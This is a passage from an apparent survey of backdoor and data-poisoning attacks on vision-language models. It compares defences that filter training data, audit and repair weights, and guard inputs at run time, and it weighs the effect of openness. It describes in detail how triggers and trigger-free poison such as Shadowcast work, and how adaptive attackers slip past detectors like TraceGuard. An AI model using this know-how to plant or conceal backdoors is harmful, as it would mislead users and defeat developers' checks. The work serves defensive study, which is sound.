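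Developers can also leave the data as they are and make the model less likely to learn from the poison. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, do this with a method called RobustIT. It is meant for models in which training changes only small adapter layers and the text embeddings. RobustIT adds a term to the usual loss L:

L + α · (‖H(x) − H(x′)‖² + ‖E(t) − E(t′)‖²)

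Here x′ is a copy of the picture x with altered colours or a horizontal flip, and t′ is a copy of the instruction t with some words removed or replaced by synonyms. H is the adapter's output, E is the text embedding, and α sets the strength of the term. The term penalises the model if these changes affect its features much. Xun and colleagues reason that a trigger depends on its exact form, whereas a flipped picture of a dog still shows a dog.

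The other part of RobustIT switches off the half of the adapter's channels that respond most strongly on average, because the researchers observed unusually strong responses in models with backdoors. Against VL-Trojan on COCO photographs, this part alone reduced the attack success rate from 82% to 8.0%, and the added loss term alone to 3.3%. Together they reduced it to 0.6% and lengthened training by 14%.

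Xun and colleagues tested the method against seven triggered attacks on Otter, an older open model, with 1% of the examples poisoned. No attack succeeded more than 3.4% of the time, and captions for ordinary pictures were mostly as good as before or better. Answers to questions about documents or positions could suffer more than captions, because a horizontal flip reverses any writing in a picture and swaps left and right.

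Li and colleagues got much worse results from RobustIT when they compared it with TraceGuard. RobustIT stopped VL-Trojan, but the model's normal performance fell by 92 points, which left the model almost useless. TraceGuard gave nearly the same protection with a loss of 1.2 points. Xun and colleagues had found that captions improved slightly with RobustIT under the same attack. The two teams used different tests and possibly different settings, so the most likely explanation is that RobustIT needs careful adjustment for each model. A developer who does not know whether there is an attack can still check normal performance, and would notice a 92-point loss.

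Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, also train on two versions of each picture, one with a small region covered, replaced or overlaid with a patch. Like RobustIT, their method keeps the model's internal features similar for both versions, but it also pushes the output probabilities apart. They argue that a model with a backdoor gives almost the same fixed response to both versions, while the wording of a normal response varies a little. Another term in the training objective controls how spread out the probabilities are, so that the model can still write normally.

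The argument suits long descriptions better than short answers. If a user asks what colour a shirt is, the answer should stay the same when a patch covers part of the sky, so penalising the same answer could lower the model's confidence in a correct one. Fang and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced attack success across three models, two tasks and six attacks, with little loss of normal quality.

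A 2026 method called BYORn replaces training responses that are implausible under the pretrained model. Effective poison can hardly avoid such responses, because training on responses the model already predicts changes it little. In principle, this test could even catch Shadowcast. The altered salad image produces hamburger-like features in the pretrained model, so a text about salad should register as implausible, even though it would look normal to a human reviewer. However, the method might also replace useful examples. Correct descriptions of medical scans may be implausible under a general model, and replacing them would defeat the purpose of tuning the model on them.

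### How close do the tests come to the attacks?

The table compares the defences that have published results on vision-language models. For TraceGuard, it covers only the nine attacks on the tuning of these models.

| Defence | Models | Attacks | Poisoning rate | Attack success after defence | Change in normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYE | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2.5 | Patches | 10% | 0 to 12.4% | −2.1 to +2.9 points |
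| TCAP | InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen3-VL | Patches, whole-picture patterns, text triggers | 10%, with some tests at 5 to 20% | 0 to 15.6% for blended patterns; up to 23.9% for text | −4.2 to +3.4 points for blended patterns |
| TraceGuard | As in each attack's original set-up | Nine, with and without triggers | As in each attack's original set-up | At most 10% for eight attacks; 39.2% for the other | −18.8 to +19.4 points |
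| RobustIT | Otter | Seven, all with triggers | 1% | 0 to 3.4% | Captions mostly as good or better |
| Patch-based method | Three models | Six, all with triggers | Low to moderate, with 5% as the typical case | Greatly reduced, according to Fang and colleagues | Small loss, according to Fang and colleagues |

Attackers have succeeded with far less poison than BYE and TCAP faced. Shadowcast needed 1.4% of a small dataset, and MABA worked at 0.2% of a large one. RobustIT's rate of 1% is more realistic. TraceGuard faced even rarer poison, as its published figures imply. If it removes a share r of the dataset, including a share R of the poison and a share f of the clean examples, the poisoning rate is

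(r − f) / (R − f)

For MP-Nav, r was 5.00%, R was 100% and f was 4.45%, which gives a rate of about 0.6%. The same calculation gives about 0.3% for BadCLIP++, an attack on CLIP-style models. TraceGuard also found all of the poison in that case.

But when Li and colleagues built new datasets to vary the poisoning rate, TraceGuard missed all of the BadCLIP++ poison at each of the four rates they tried between 0 and 5%, even though it discarded 10% of the data. It found all of the poison at 20%. TraceGuard can therefore succeed at a poisoning rate of 0.3% in one dataset and fail at a higher one in another, so its success at low rates may depend on the clean examples in the dataset.

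Evidence on trigger-free poisoning comes almost entirely from Li and colleagues' comparison. In addition to their results for TraceGuard, they found that RobustIT reduced Shadowcast's success by 90 points and MP-Nav's by 94, while normal accuracy fell by 14 and 37 points, respectively. Removing the poison by hand also lowered accuracy, by about 20 points on Shadowcast and 18 on MP-Nav, so only the loss on MP-Nav clearly counts against RobustIT. Nobody has reported how BYE or TCAP perform against these attacks.

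An attacker who has read about a defence can try to avoid it. Rong and colleagues simulated this by placing several patches in each picture to spread out the model's attention. BYE still found 89% of the poisoned examples, and the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time. The results with blended patterns suggest that an informed attacker would choose a different kind of trigger. RobustIT was tested only against existing attacks, none designed to survive its flips and colour changes. An attacker might get past it by simulating those changes while making the poisoned pictures, as Xu and colleagues did with compression.

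Li and colleagues also tested TraceGuard against attackers who knew exactly how it works. Rewording the poisoned texts in up to eight ways did not hide the MP-Nav or BadCLIP++ attacks. Adjusting the pictures so that TraceGuard would classify them as normal helped the attacker avoid some detection but ruined the attack, cutting MP-Nav's success rate from 94% to 4% even without any defence. This would be expected if the poison needs the patterns that TraceGuard detects.

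A third attack, on an image-search system, did not follow this pattern. When the attack used just two alternative wordings, TraceGuard found 13% of the poison, down from 100%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Without filtering, the reworded attack succeeded 34% of the time on average, compared with 26% for the original, so hiding the poison had not obviously weakened it. These rates varied widely between training runs, and the attack was never very reliable, but the results show that an attacker can sometimes avoid TraceGuard and still change the model.

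## Can a model that is already poisoned be found, repaired or guarded?

A person who downloads a finished model usually can't use filters such as BYE or TraceGuard, because those need the training examples. That person may have only the weights and some ordinary pictures, but can still look for signs of poison in the model's behaviour, change the weights so that the poison stops working, or check each input while the model is in use.

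Comparing files can narrow the search. If a publisher claims to have tuned only the connector, the vision encoder and the language model should match their official releases exactly, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a checksum would reveal any change. The comparison doesn't help when the publisher openly tuned the language model too, as in the LLaVA recipe.

### Auditing a model without knowing the trigger

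An auditor who knew the trigger could add it to a few pictures and check the model's answers. Without knowing it, the auditor would have far too many possible patches, patterns and phrases to try. The auditor can still look for effects on ordinary inputs, which are the inputs that trigger-free poisoning targets.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, describe an audit of this kind for text models, released in October. It targets attacks like those in *PoisonForge*, which make a model mention chosen content, such as a place name, on one writing task. The auditor can query both the tuned model and the base model it came from, but knows neither the task nor the content. The audit has two steps:

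1. Give both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and compare their next-token probabilities. Keep the three tasks with the largest average difference.
2. Collect 90 responses from each model on each of these tasks. Flag the tuned model if at least 60% of its responses share a new phrase, meaning one with a word that is absent from the prompt and from all the base model's responses.

If p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, the difference in the first step is

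D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

and the sums run over all possible tokens. D is zero when the models agree completely.

Sun and colleagues poisoned 108 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10 to 50 examples each, alongside 1,000 clean ones. The attack succeeded in 53 copies, meaning the chosen content appeared in at least 60% of responses on the target task. The audit named the right task for 45 of these 53 and for 11 of the 55 weaker attacks. It flagged one of 30 clean models. Without the comparison to the base model, the second step found suspicious phrases in 28 of the 30 clean models, because many tasks have stock phrases of their own.

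One false alarm per 30 clean models is a lot if poisoned models are rare. Suppose 30 of 30,000 models on a website carry a successful attack. At these rates, the audit would find about 25 of them but also flag about 1,000 clean models. The audit returns the repeated phrase, so a person can dismiss one like "make sure", which caused the false alarm in the clean model, and investigate an unexplained brand name further.

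The audit depends heavily on the list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. The audit also did worse when the clean training data was more varied, because harmless changes filled the shortlist. With 20 clean tasks in the training data, it identified the right task for 8 of 12 poisoned models, but with 40 or 100 it identified at most 2. Extending the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought the number back to 8, but required 3.3 times as much response generation in the second step.

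#### What would have to change for images

The auditor would need a list of pictures as well as tasks, and pictures can show far more than 141 kinds of thing. Shadowcast changed a model's answers about hamburgers or about one politician, so an audit could find the poisoning only if the test pictures included the affected subject.

A suitable base model may not exist either. LLaVA-1.5 began as a text model and a separate vision encoder, so it has no earlier version that could answer questions about pictures. The method would be easier to apply to a model tuned from a complete vision-language model such as Qwen3-VL.

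Searching for new phrases should work for Shadowcast's label attacks, since a good base model would rarely call Donald Trump "Joe Biden". The persuasion attacks would be harder to detect, because a clean model asked whether a hamburger is healthy will probably use the word "healthy" while saying that it isn't. In the text experiments, when the planted word was "Birds" and the target task was writing verse, the base model also used the word, and the second step missed two of the three successful attacks. An auditor could compare the meaning of the answers instead of their wording, but would then have to measure the false alarms again.

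Image backdoors would still escape, because none of the test pictures would contain the trigger. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, try to expose them through the mistakes a model makes when it can hardly make out a picture. They argue that poisoned training makes the attacker's target word more likely in general, although the contents of a clear picture normally hide this. Their method adds noise to a picture and computes a new score for each possible next word:

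new score = (1 + λ) · score with the noisy picture − λ · score with the clear picture

Suppose λ = 1, "beach" scores 8 with the clear picture and 5 with the noisy one, and "dog" scores 1 and 4. The new scores are 2 for "beach" and 7 for "dog", so the model writes "dog". HalluProbe does this for 100 ordinary pictures and discards words that also appear when it uses a decoding method designed to reduce such mistakes. A clean model's remaining words should vary from picture to picture. HalluProbe flags the model if one word is much more common than the next most common.

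Guo and colleagues report an accuracy above 90% across six attacks and three models. The auditor needs the model's weights, which are available for an open model, and a known backdoored model to set the threshold for "much more common". That threshold may not suit other models or attacks. The method looks for a single target word, so it would probably miss a backdoor that lets the attacker choose a new response each time. The main experiments don't include clean-label attacks.

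Auditors can also test a vision encoder before anyone builds on it. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports a detector for CLIP-type models that found 91 to 98% of backdoored models, taking about four to six minutes per model. Roughly one in eight models it flagged was clean. However, these tests used text triggers, and LLaVA-1.5 uses only CLIP's image encoder.

### Repairing the weights

The simplest repair is to train the model further on clean examples. This affects a backdoor only indirectly, because clean examples don't contain the trigger and so don't train the model to correct its triggered answer. A well-made backdoored model also answers clean examples correctly to begin with, so training on them changes its weights little. Another repair is pruning, which switches off units that look suspicious or stay inactive on clean inputs, in case the backdoor relies on them.

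In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried both repairs on a poisoned connector. Their attacker publishes a connector for others to install between an official encoder and an official language model. The main target was PandaGPT, an open model that sends images, sounds and text through the same connector. The researchers trained the connector on one picture, 49 altered copies of it and 450 clean examples. The connector learned to map the picture's features to a small region of its output space, and outputs in that region make the language model write a fixed sentence.

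To set off the backdoor, the attacker takes any other input and calculates small changes that move its converted features into the same region. For pictures, the changes were at most 32 steps per colour value, four times Shadowcast's limit. The researchers then repaired the connector and measured how often the attack still worked:

| Repair | Images | Audio | Text | Caption quality (0.185 before repair) |
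|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass of clean training | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.175 |
| 10 passes | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.191 |
| 20 passes | 81.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.188 |
| 30% pruned | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.171 |
| 40% pruned | 4.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 0.165 |

Wang and colleagues explain that the backdoor is part of the same mapping that the connector needs for ordinary inputs. A repair strong enough to break the backdoor therefore also damages normal use, and a gentler one leaves both intact. At 40%, caption quality fell by 11%, which some users might accept. But a user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success rate, so they can't tell that 30% was too little and 40% was nearly enough.

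The figures for clean training are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attacker also optimises the inputs. When the researchers optimised inputs for a connector that nobody had poisoned, the model wrote the sentence 81.5% of the time for images, 98.5% for audio and 99.2% for text. The 81.0% that remained after 20 passes is therefore no higher than an attacker could achieve without a backdoor. The two attacks optimise the inputs differently, so the match could be a coincidence. A fairer test would apply the same 20 passes to a clean connector and attack both in the same way. The text results also have little practical meaning, because the researchers altered the numbers that represent the text inside the encoder, which nobody can do by typing.

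#### Removing a few directions

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that backdoors survive ordinary repairs, using conventional triggers. Yang and colleagues studied the update ΔW, the difference between a tuned connector's weights W and the original weights. ΔW has a few main directions along which it changes its input most. They compared the five main directions of poisoned and clean updates for six attacks on LLaVA-1.5. Most of the poisoned directions lay within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but in every attack one was more than 70 degrees away.

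Removing that direction from the update reduced the attack success rate to zero. Clean training and three pruning methods had left in place at least 93% of the update's strength along such directions, which would explain why these repairs so often fail.

A user who suspects a model has no clean version of it to compare. Yang and colleagues found that a rough substitute is good enough. Their method, OrthoPurify, starts from the public original weights and trains them on a small clean set for 2 to 16 steps. This is far too little to produce a useful model, but the main directions of the update settle almost immediately. OrthoPurify then collects the suspect directions, those more than 50 degrees from the clean ones, in a matrix D and subtracts their contribution:

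repaired W = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

This repair reduced the success rates of all six attacks to near zero on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, with little or no loss of normal performance. The repaired models run as fast as before.

This is compatible with the explanation that a backdoor shares the mapping for normal use, because the backdoor seems to need both the shared directions and an extra one of its own. When Yang and colleagues kept only the suspect direction and removed the rest of the update, the attack mostly failed too. That would explain why removing only the extra direction can disable the backdoor, while pruning whole units does too much damage or too little. Nobody has tried OrthoPurify on Wang and colleagues' connector, where the attack works differently.

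The repair also needs clean examples that resemble the data used to tune the suspect model. If someone tuned a model on medical scans and the user repairs it with holiday photographs, OrthoPurify might remove some directions that encode medical knowledge. All six attacks used image triggers, so these results don't show whether trigger-free poison leaves a separate direction to remove.

### Guarding a model while it runs

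Users can also leave the weights alone and check each input. CleanSight, the guard that Zhang and colleagues developed, relies on a pattern they call attention stealing. In LLaVA-1.5's middle layers, the model normally pays much less attention to the image tokens than to the user's question. When a picture contains a trigger, its tokens draw attention away from the question. For each attention head in three of these layers, CleanSight computes

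S = attention to image tokens / attention to question tokens

A head that gives 20% of its attention to the image and 40% to the question has S = 0.5. If a trigger changes those shares to 50% and 10%, S rises to 5. CleanSight compares all the ratios for an input with their averages μ and standard deviations σ on 200 clean examples:

d = √ Σ ((S − μ) / σ)²

If d is higher than it is for 99% of the clean examples, CleanSight treats the input as poisoned. It then finds the image tokens that receive unusually high attention from any head and makes the remaining layers ignore them.

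Zhang and colleagues showed that attention helps cause the attack. When they spread attention evenly over the image tokens, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger was still in the picture. Removing 90% of the image tokens at random had almost no effect on the attack.

Across six attacks and four datasets, CleanSight reduced attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 from above 92% to at most 4.7%. The highest remaining rate was for TrojVLM. Zhang and colleagues think this attack shifts attention less because most of the answer still describes the picture. Accuracy on clean questions fell by no more than about four points in ten of twelve tests, but by 6 and 13 points in the other two. Half of the training examples in these tests were poisoned. When 1% were poisoned, CleanSight still reduced success rates to 2.7% or less, and it wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of clean inputs. It also stopped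 three attacks completely on Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also tested CleanSight against attackers who knew about it and added penalties to the training loss to hide the attention pattern. These attacks succeeded at most 7.4% of the time. The test is demanding because it gives the attacker control of the training.

*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need any clean examples. It runs the model once and groups the image tokens in each layer by how much attention they receive. It collects the group with the most attention from every layer, then selects only the collected tokens that are in or next to a group from the second half of the layers, where triggers have the strongest effect. It sets those tokens to zero and has the model answer again.

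PurMM reduced the attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 83–99.6% to 0.8–5.4% when the trigger was a small black square and 10% of the data was poisoned. The model then correctly answered 84% of the triggered questions in one science dataset. PurMM worked less well on InternVL2.5, where the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time on one dataset and 27.3% on another. PurMM doesn't check whether an input is suspicious, so it also removes tokens from clean pictures. This lowered InternVL2.5's accuracy on the science questions by about eight points.

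These guards, unlike a repair, add work to every query and leave the backdoor in the weights, as Yang and colleagues point out. PurMM has the model process each query twice, which could roughly double the computation, though Jiang and colleagues report that it is still more efficient than methods that clean each picture with an image generator. CleanSight works within a single run, so it should add less computation than PurMM.

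Rong, Huang and colleagues propose a third guard, Trap on Text, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*. It needs neither clean examples nor access to the model's attention. The guard replaces every token of the user's question with a random one and has the model answer again. If the input is normal, the answer should change completely and the model should become less confident. If the two answers share a phrase and the model is about equally confident in both, the guard flags the input. With 10% of the data poisoned, at most 0.3% of attacks got past it, and accuracy on clean questions did not change. The model has to generate at least one extra answer per question.

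### Text triggers and poison without a trigger

These guards were built for triggers in pictures, but text triggers were the most reliable in *BackdoorVLM*. PurMM can't remove a text trigger because it only deletes image tokens. CleanSight might detect one, though none of its experiments used a text trigger. A trigger in the question could draw attention away from the picture and make S unusually low, and d rises whether S is too high or too low. But CleanSight would then remove parts of the picture and leave the trigger in place. Refusing to answer flagged inputs would be safer, although users would lose answers to some harmless questions.

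Trap on Text has the opposite problem. Scrambling the question destroys a text trigger, so the second answer is normal and differs from the first, just as it would for a clean input, and the guard lets the attacker's original answer through. Rong and colleagues tested a trigger that combined an image pattern with an added word, and reduced its success from 32% to 4.5% in one case and from 22% to 0.7% in another, but these attacks were weak to begin with. A model that had fully learned to require both parts, as some did in *BackdoorVLM*, should give a different answer once the word is gone, and the guard would miss the attack.

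An attacker may not be limited to the kind of trigger used in training. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes an attack that takes a backdoor planted through one type of input and builds a trigger for it in another, without changing the model again. If this works well for backdoors planted through images, a guard that checks only the image could miss those too.

Guards of this kind have almost nothing to detect when the poison needs no trigger. If a user gives a model poisoned by Shadowcast an ordinary photograph of a hamburger, the picture contains nothing the attacker added. The tokens that receive the most attention probably show the hamburger, so deleting them would remove what the user asked about. Scrambling the question would change the answer, as it normally does. CleanSight's clean examples don't help either, because the guard records the poisoned model's own attention on them and would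 treat the model's usual reaction to hamburgers as normal.

A user could instead send each question to a second, independently trained model and look into any disagreement. This would roughly double the computation, and even unpoisoned models often disagree. It would also fail if both models had been trained on the same poisoned dataset.

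## Does openness make poisoning easier?

The paper that introduced the MABA attack begins by claiming that instruction tuning makes vision-language models more vulnerable to backdoors because of "their open design". Liang and colleagues do not define the phrase, but their introduction refers to an "open fine-tuning process, accepting input from various sources". "Open" therefore seems to describe who can supply the training data, not whether the weights are public. The VL-Trojan paper uses the word similarly, describing an "open setup" in which developers use outsourced datasets or have a commercial model such as GPT-4 write the examples, both of which a company can do while keeping its weights secret.

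Neither paper measures how much openness matters. The MABA experiments used OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2, which all have public weights, so there was no closed model for comparison. The two works that the introduction cites for the claim are about attacks on object detectors. Liang and colleagues report that instruction tuning raised OpenFlamingo's caption score from 74 to 87, and they suggest that the same training increases the risk from a poisoned instruction set. But developers of closed models use instruction tuning too, so this would not put open models at greater risk than closed ones.

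The claim could still be right, because several parts of an open release might help an attacker.

### How openness could help an attacker

A project helps attackers most directly when it lets strangers contribute examples, as LeRobot does. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues argue that attackers can rarely write into a victim's data, because developers typically use carefully selected private data. Their argument works well for a company that tunes a model on its own records, but it applies less to LLaVA-OneVision-2, which took most of its image instructions from other people's collections. Accepting outside data is still a separate decision from publishing a model, since a team could write every example itself and then publish everything.

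A public vision encoder lets an attacker tailor poisoned images to the model being targeted. Xu and colleagues took an average of 86 seconds to make each Shadowcast image on one workstation graphics card, so 50 images would take about 72 minutes. Knowing the encoder can also reduce the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. VL-Trojan succeeded more than 80% of the time with 23 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the dataset. Older triggers designed without the encoder had almost no effect at the same poisoning rate.

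An attacker can reuse the same work against several models if they share an encoder. OpenFlamingo, Otter and LLaVA-1.5 all use the ViT-L size of CLIP. VL-Trojan's success rate stayed high on all three sizes of OpenFlamingo. LLaVA-1.5's version of CLIP accepts larger images and has somewhat different weights, so poison fitted to OpenFlamingo might work less well there. A popular encoder is still a weak point that many open-weight models share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists fewer single points of failure among the benefits of open-weight models, which is true in the sense that no single company can switch them all off.

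If the recipe and data are also public, an attacker can test the poison before contributing it. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 in about a day on eight GPUs. Anyone who can rent such a machine can add poison to the public mixture, train the model, measure the result and try again. This removes much of the uncertainty for an attacker who would otherwise get only one attempt, although the victim may use a different mixture or learning rate.

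If a developer's filters are public, an attacker can test poisoned examples against them before submitting any. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on text models and cites evidence that an attacker who knows how a developer filters data can design poison that passes. FineVision's quality scores, for example, came from Qwen models that anyone can download. An attacker could score a batch of poisoned examples with the same models and submit only those that scored highest.

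Openness also helps poison spread, since many models can be built from one dataset or model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes how poisoned LoRA adapters spread when people merge them into other models and upload the results. The scanners on public model sites look for code that runs when a user loads a file, and do not test how the model behaves.

Even a developer who tunes a model on private data can expose information about those data if the starting model comes from a stranger. Li and colleagues describe an attack called Privacy Backdoors, in which the attacker alters a public model's weights before a company tunes it on confidential records. For CLIP-type models, the attacker first raises the loss on certain records. If the company's data contain one of those records, tuning lowers its loss, and the attacker can detect the difference by querying the finished model. The attacker can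 thus learn who or what is in the private data without touching those data.

All these advantages apply only to attacks on later training. Publishing a model's weights cannot help anyone poison the data that trained it, because that training is over. It exposes people who build on the model afterwards, and perhaps the original developer, if the next version reuses the same encoder or recipe.

### What does secrecy protect?

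No experiment compares an open vision-language model with a closed one under the same poisoning attack. The closest experiments compare poison fitted to the target model itself with poison fitted to a surrogate model.

Liang and colleagues tested the VL-Trojan patch after fitting it to three encoders other than the target's. Its success rate fell by about 99 percentage points with the two encoders that shared the target's general design, but it still worked most of the time with a convolutional network, an older design. An attacker who cannot test the poison would therefore have trouble predicting which substitute encoder to use. Jian and Yang's attacks on preference training also became much less effective when the attacker guessed the wrong model.

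Keeping the encoder secret can thus make poisoned images fitted to it much less effective, but it does much less against other kinds of poison. A text trigger brought VL-Trojan back to within about two percentage points of its original success rate. The MABA paper found that triggers carry over best when they are distinctive and do not depend on a particular model. One of the most reliable triggers in that paper, a simple pattern blended over the whole image, requires no knowledge of the encoder.

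Shadowcast falls between these cases. Xu and colleagues used surrogate models that differed from LLaVA-1.5 in all three parts, and most of the attacks still worked, though less well. An attacker could make up for some of the loss by contributing more examples. Xu and colleagues consider it less realistic for an attacker to know a closed model's encoder.

These tests may overstate how well poison would transfer to a closed model. All of VL-Trojan's surrogate encoders were versions of CLIP, as was the target. A company's own encoder, trained on private data, might respond quite differently to small changes in pixels.

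Security researchers have long distrusted defences that depend on secrecy. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 1883 that a system should stay secure even when its opponents know how it works. In encryption, the only secret is a key, which the owner can replace if someone steals it. A private vision encoder is a poor substitute for a key because the developer would have to train a new encoder if it leaked.

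Random selection of training data comes closer to a key. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a hash of a large pool of examples, then use random numbers from a public service to choose which ones to train on. They propose this mainly to restrain a dishonest developer, but it would also hinder an outsider who knows the entire recipe. If the developer trains on a quarter of the pool, an attacker who wants about 50 poisoned examples in the training set has to get about 200 into the pool, which gives a reviewer four times as many chances to notice one. Zingg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether such methods reduce poisoning without making the model much worse.

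### Closed models learn from outsiders too

Alibaba did not publish Qwen3-VL's training data, but outsiders wrote part of it. A company that publishes nothing can use the same sources or buy examples from contractors. Someone who posts poisoned pictures online usually cannot tell whether or when any developer will collect them.

A successful attack on a popular closed model could also reach more people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. An attacker who wants to mislead as many people as possible might prefer one popular closed model to dozens of small open ones, even if the attack is much less likely to work.

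Outsiders can also supply training data to some closed models through a fine-tuning service. A customer uploads training examples, the company trains a separate copy of its model on them, and the customer uses that copy without receiving the weights. Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model with this kind of access.

Training examples alone can change a closed model. Souly and colleagues used them to teach GPT-3.5-turbo, which is closed, to switch to German after a trigger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning service. It adds that removing safety training is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that the developer then has no way to reverse it. One team removed the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, an open model,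 with less than $200 worth of computing. Both experiments on closed models used text, so they are only indirect evidence about poisoned images.

A poisoned upload affects only the customer's copy of the model. The customer may be a victim, such as a shop that downloads a public set of product photographs without knowing that someone has altered a few. Or the customer may be the attacker, who builds an app on the poisoned copy and tells users that it runs on a well-known company's model.

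An honest customer has fewer defences than someone who tunes an open model. The customer can still run TraceGuard, which needs only the examples and a separate CLIP model, or search the uploaded data by hand. BYE, TCAP and CleanSight need access to the model's attention, and OrthoPurify has to change its weights, so only the company could use them. A customer who suspects poison would have to either ask the company to investigate or start again with other data.

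### What can outsiders check in an open model?

Supporters of openness often compare models with open-source software, where many people can read the code and report what they find. Zingg and colleagues argue that the comparison fails for language models. They conclude that publishing data and weights does not meaningfully help people detect poisoned models, and that the effect of publishing the training code is unclear. The code could reveal a developer who manipulated the order or selection of the data, but it also shows attackers how the filters work.

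Their first reason is that outsiders cannot confirm where the weights came from. With much open-source software, a user can rebuild the program from the published code and check that the result matches the official version exactly. Users cannot do this with large models, because training is expensive and two runs on the same data usually produce different weights. A dishonest developer could therefore publish clean data and release a model trained on something else.

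Large language models are also trained on too much text for anyone to inspect closely, and a few poisoned documents may be enough to compromise a model. Zingg and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that someone can plant a backdoor that is provably undetectable, even to a person with full access to the model. Detectors that examine the finished model find some poison, but they often fail when it has no trigger. If somebody does find poisoned data, the developer can plausibly say it was already there when the team collected it.

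Visual instruction tuning is a more favourable case, because its datasets are smaller. An outsider could search all 665,000 examples in the LLaVA-1.5 mixture with TraceGuard in a few hours, or repeat the training in about a day. What repeating the training would reveal depends on the poison:

| Where is the poison? | What would happen if an outsider trained the model again on the public data? |
|---|---|
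| In the public data | The new model would learn the same behaviour, so the two models would agree |
| Only in secret data, without a trigger | The two models would give different answers about the affected subject, if someone asked about it |
| Only in secret data, with a trigger | The two models would behave alike until someone used the trigger |

In the last case, the outsider could compare the weights instead. Yang and colleagues developed OrthoPurify to repair models with image triggers, but its search for unusual directions in a connector's weights might also work as a test. The search needs both the original public weights and the suspect ones. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* found that the edits it tested can remain visible when someone compares a text model with a trusted reference copy, although it studied direct changes to weights rather than poisoned data.

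Searching public data for poisoned examples is useful but unreliable. Carlini and colleagues could look for replaced pictures in LAION-400M only because the list of addresses was public. However, TraceGuard's success against Shadowcast depended heavily on the choice of encoder. A closed developer can run the same searches privately, but publishing the data lets more people try, with different methods and no reason to hide what they find. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues expect outside testing of models with open weights to make the discovery of harmful flaws more likely, but they do not consider it guaranteed.

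Some of what goes into an open model remains hidden even when the developer publishes every training example. GPT-4 wrote answers used to train the first LLaVA, and outsiders can read those answers but cannot inspect GPT-4. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a model can inherit traits from another model by training on its outputs, so the lack of access to GPT-4 could matter even if each answer looks normal.

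Attested training might eventually let people verify where a model's weights came from. The training program runs inside secure hardware, which signs a record of the code, the data and the finished weights. Anyone who trusts the hardware's manufacturer can then check that the three belong together, but the public can do the full check only if the developer publishes all of them. So far, researchers have shown that the method is practical only for small models and for fine-tuning, which includes visual instruction tuning. The signed record would prove which examples the developer used, but someone would still have to check them for poisoning.

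#### Fixing a model after release

A company with a closed model can replace it for all its users at once. An open model's developer can publish a corrected version, but cannot recall the old one or make people update. Some users run the model without an internet connection and may never hear about the problem. Others have tuned it further and would have to repeat that tuning on the new version. Bengio and colleagues describe methods for working out whether one model descends from another, which could help find affected models, but mapping all the relationships between open models would be a large project.

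Zingg and colleagues argue that only training from scratch is certain to repair a model, because methods that take less compute, such as further tuning, can fail or merely hide the problem. But if the poison entered through visual instruction data, a developer would only need to remove the poisoned examples and repeat the instruction tuning from the earlier, clean checkpoint. If the data are public, everyone who used them can do this for their own model without waiting for the original developer, once they know which examples to remove.

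### What have official assessments concluded?

Governments have mostly asked whether open weights help people misuse AI on purpose. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) consulted the public on this in 2024 and received 332 comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict open weights at that time.

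NTIA's executive summary does not mention data poisoning, and it covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. That excludes the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, on which researchers have tested many poisoning attacks. NTIA's recommendation to judge open models by their marginal risk is still useful here. Marginal risk is the risk they add to what closed models and other existing technology already pose. For a public vision encoder, a rough measure of marginal risk is how much the attack success rate drops when the attacker has to use a surrogate encoder instead. In the VL-Trojan experiments, that drop ranges from about 2 to 99 percentage points, so a single estimate of the risk from openness would hide most of the variation.

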